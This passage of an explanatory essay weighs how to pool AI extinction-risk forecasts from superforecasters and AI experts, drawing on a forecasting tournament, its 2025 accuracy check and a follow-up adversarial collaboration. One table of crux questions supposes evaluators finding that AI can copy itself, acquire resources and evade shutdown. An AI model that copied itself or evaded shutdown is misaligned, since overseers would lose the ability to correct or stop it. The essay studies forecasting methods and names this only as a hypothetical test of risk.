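| AI causes extinction, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The institute counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. On that question, the experts' median forecast was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100.

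Equal weighting can apply to groups or to people. If each group counts the same, the mean of the superforecasters' median (0.38%) and the AI experts' median (3%) is 1.7%. If each person counts the same, the weighted mean of the two medians is 1.0%, because 88 superforecasters answered and only 29 AI experts did, which gives superforecasters three-quarters of the weight. That share depends on who signed up and stayed, and nothing about AI risk makes it the right one.

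Selecting forecasters by reciprocal score also lowers the figure sharply. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best scores (16 people), the median extinction forecast was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts (five people) it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting each other, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have discussed forecasts together for years, so a high score may reflect familiarity more than judgement. Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scores correlate with short-run accuracy, but nobody knows whether they correlate with the accuracy of forecasts about 2100.

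### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite the prizes for persuasion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

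Some participants had simpler explanations. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the results, one said that comment threads were a poor place to settle such complicated questions. Another said they barely got to know their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and kept losing motivation because everything took so long. Experts who didn't expect to change anyone's mind had little reason to stay, and commenters also pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

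Recruitment also affected who counted as an expert. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The experts also did not all know more about AI risk than the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought he knew as much about it as any expert he dealt with, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The essay also points out that the two groups gave similar answers where good past data existed, as with global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe.

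### The 2025 accuracy check

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the institute's scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

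Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between superforecasters and domain experts did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, enough to move someone from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. But the median did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat one that assumed no change. The questions suited these algorithms because many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

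AI was an exception, because it moved much faster than either group expected. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
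| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, though still not well. The typical expert expected the olympiad gold in 2030, and the typical superforecaster expected it in 2035.

The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only on AI.

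### The test questions decide the weights

Suppose an analyst wants to weight the two groups by their records before pooling their extinction forecasts. One natural method is to ask how probable each group made the results, as in Cooke's coin example. Multiplying the four AI probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts:

- Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031
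- Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020

The ratio is about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which would give them 98% of the weight.

Multiplying is valid only if the four outcomes were independent, and they were not, because the same general improvement in language models raised scores in maths, exam questions and reading. Calleo's correction for dependent questions would shrink the ratio. It falls to about 8 to 1 (the square root of 65) if the four outcomes carry as much information as two independent ones, and to 2.8 to 1 (the fourth root) if they carry as much as one.

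The weights also depend on the scoring rule. The average Brier score on the four outcomes is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Weighting each group by one divided by its score gives the experts only 58% of the weight.

| Test used to set the weights | Experts' weight | Weighted mean, extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 questions | about 50% | 1.7% |
| Four AI outcomes, Brier scores | 58% | 1.9% |
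| Four AI outcomes, counted as one | 74% | 2.3% |
| Four AI outcomes, counted as two | 89% | 2.7% |
| Four AI outcomes, counted as independent | 98% | 3.0% |

The two climate results would instead shift weight towards the superforecasters. Giving them 98% of the weight would produce a pooled risk of 0.4%. The choice of test questions therefore determines which group gets more weight, and the pooled risk can be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.0%.

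Seed questions should come from the same field as the real forecast, which is a reason to use only the AI questions. But an analyst who picks these four after seeing the results has picked cases where AI beat expectations, and any such set will favour whichever group expected more progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in an earlier contest on AI benchmarks, organised in 2021 by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, both professional forecasters and experts expected too little progress, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Weights based on that contest would have favoured the forecasters. An analyst can avoid this selection problem by fixing the questions and the scoring method before any of the questions resolve.

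Weighting individual participants by their accuracy would be no easier to justify. The institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. In the outbreak survey by Parry and colleagues, by contrast, the most accurate forecasters gave lower risks than the full panel. A score based on 38 questions is partly luck, which would hide a weak link between accuracy and risk estimates. The tournament therefore doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant to forecasting long-run risk, but it gives no reason to expect that favouring the accurate participants would bring the risk estimate closer to the truth.

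### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants.

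The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. Over eight weeks the participants read, forecast, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

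The sceptical group's median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to recent policy developments rather than the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were paying more attention to AI.

The project was meant to explain the disagreement, not to produce a joint forecast. Anyone who wants one from these 22 people has several to choose from:

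| Aggregation rule | Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 22 final answers | 12% |
| Mean of the two group medians (20% and 0.12%) | 10% |
| Median of all 22 final answers | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the two group medians | 1.7% |

The highest final answer among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 answers is the midpoint of these two. The median therefore depends on the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group, neither of whom is typical of their group.

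None of the four figures estimates what experts in general believe, because the organisers chose participants from two extremes and made the groups the same size. With two sceptics for every concerned participant, the mean would be 8% instead of 12%. The geometric mean of odds is also weakly justified here. It assumes that forecasters share their evidence, and after eight weeks the panel shared most of it. But it also treats the difference between 0.12% and 0.01% as meaningful, although several participants said their long-run forecasts were rough guesses.

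### Which events would change their minds

The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the best of them. For each event, participants estimated its probability and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The analysts then calculated the risk if it did not happen, since the two risks, weighted by the event's probability, must average to the person's original forecast.

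These are the group medians for some of the more informative questions. Before answering them, the concerned group gave a median risk of 25% and the sceptical group 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptical | Catastrophe risk if it happens: concerned / sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
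| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| Evaluators such as METR find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% |

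Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would take a shift among superforecasters seriously, but a shift among AI safety researchers would not change their median forecast. After that, the concerned group cared most about whether researchers can make AI systems safe, and the sceptics cared most about lethal technology and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Some popular topics barely mattered to either group, such as whether the US economy grows by 4% a year or whether the government requires tests before AI systems are released.

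METR's question was the one most likely to bring the groups together, but it would explain little of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the concerned participant rises to 30.5% and the sceptic hardly moves, so the gap grows to 30.3 points. If they don't, the concerned participant falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. The analysts pooled the pair's views on how likely the finding is, again with the geometric mean of odds, and got 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or just under 22 points, which is about one point, or roughly 5%, smaller than the original gap.

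This is partly because someone who puts a catastrophe at 0.1% cannot expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since their possible future estimates have to average 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about each event separately, so they don't know how far several surprises at once would move people. The answer to a question can even widen the gap between the groups. If the five safety researchers do not halve their estimates, which both groups think is the more likely outcome, the concerned group becomes more worried and the sceptics don't change their estimates.

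Lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about timing explains more of it. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and a severe drop in human well-being. The mean and the geometric mean of odds both pool those two answers to 35%, whereas they differ by a factor of six on the groups' risk forecasts for 2100.

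### Track record, subject knowledge or both figures

The case for using the superforecasters' figure is that they have shown they can turn evidence into accurate probabilities, and they have less reason than AI specialists to think AI is especially important. But most of their record is on questions about politics and economics that resolved within two years. They were no more accurate than the experts on the tournament's short-run questions, and less accurate on those about AI. Other forecasters also have good records, and a commenter on the institute's announcement named some, including the group Samotsvety, whose estimates of AI risk are higher than the average superforecaster's.

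Accepting the experts' view of how fast AI was moving would have raised the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, but probably left them well below the experts'. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the experts went from 2% to 6%. Views on speed can also change quickly, and by 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts did.

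The case for the experts rests on their better AI forecasts and their knowledge of how the systems work. Some evidence also suggests that subject knowledge helps over long periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and co-authors found that experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, although they were much less accurate than over two years. But those forecasts were about things that change slowly. Extinction from AI has no record to extrapolate from, and people who know how to train a model don't necessarily know how governments would respond to a dangerous one. As with the AI Impacts survey, people worried about AI may also have been more likely to take part in the tournament.

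The institute published the two groups' forecasts side by side. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that policy debates rarely state a starting probability, and that two published figures give people something to compare their own views with, even if both are wrong. Publishing both seems the best option for extinction by 2100. No available test shows which group deserves more weight, and almost nobody in the adversarial collaboration held a view close to its pooled figures of 10% and 1.7%. For AI capabilities over the next few years, the experts' record gives them a modest advantage, so a pooled forecast that leans towards them is easier to defend.

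Separate forecasts from superforecasters and domain experts are harder to act on than a single figure, but some decisions don't depend on which group is right. In the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when they divided a hypothetical $50 billion from scratch after the tournament.

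More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and some will test the two groups' forecasts much better than others. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.
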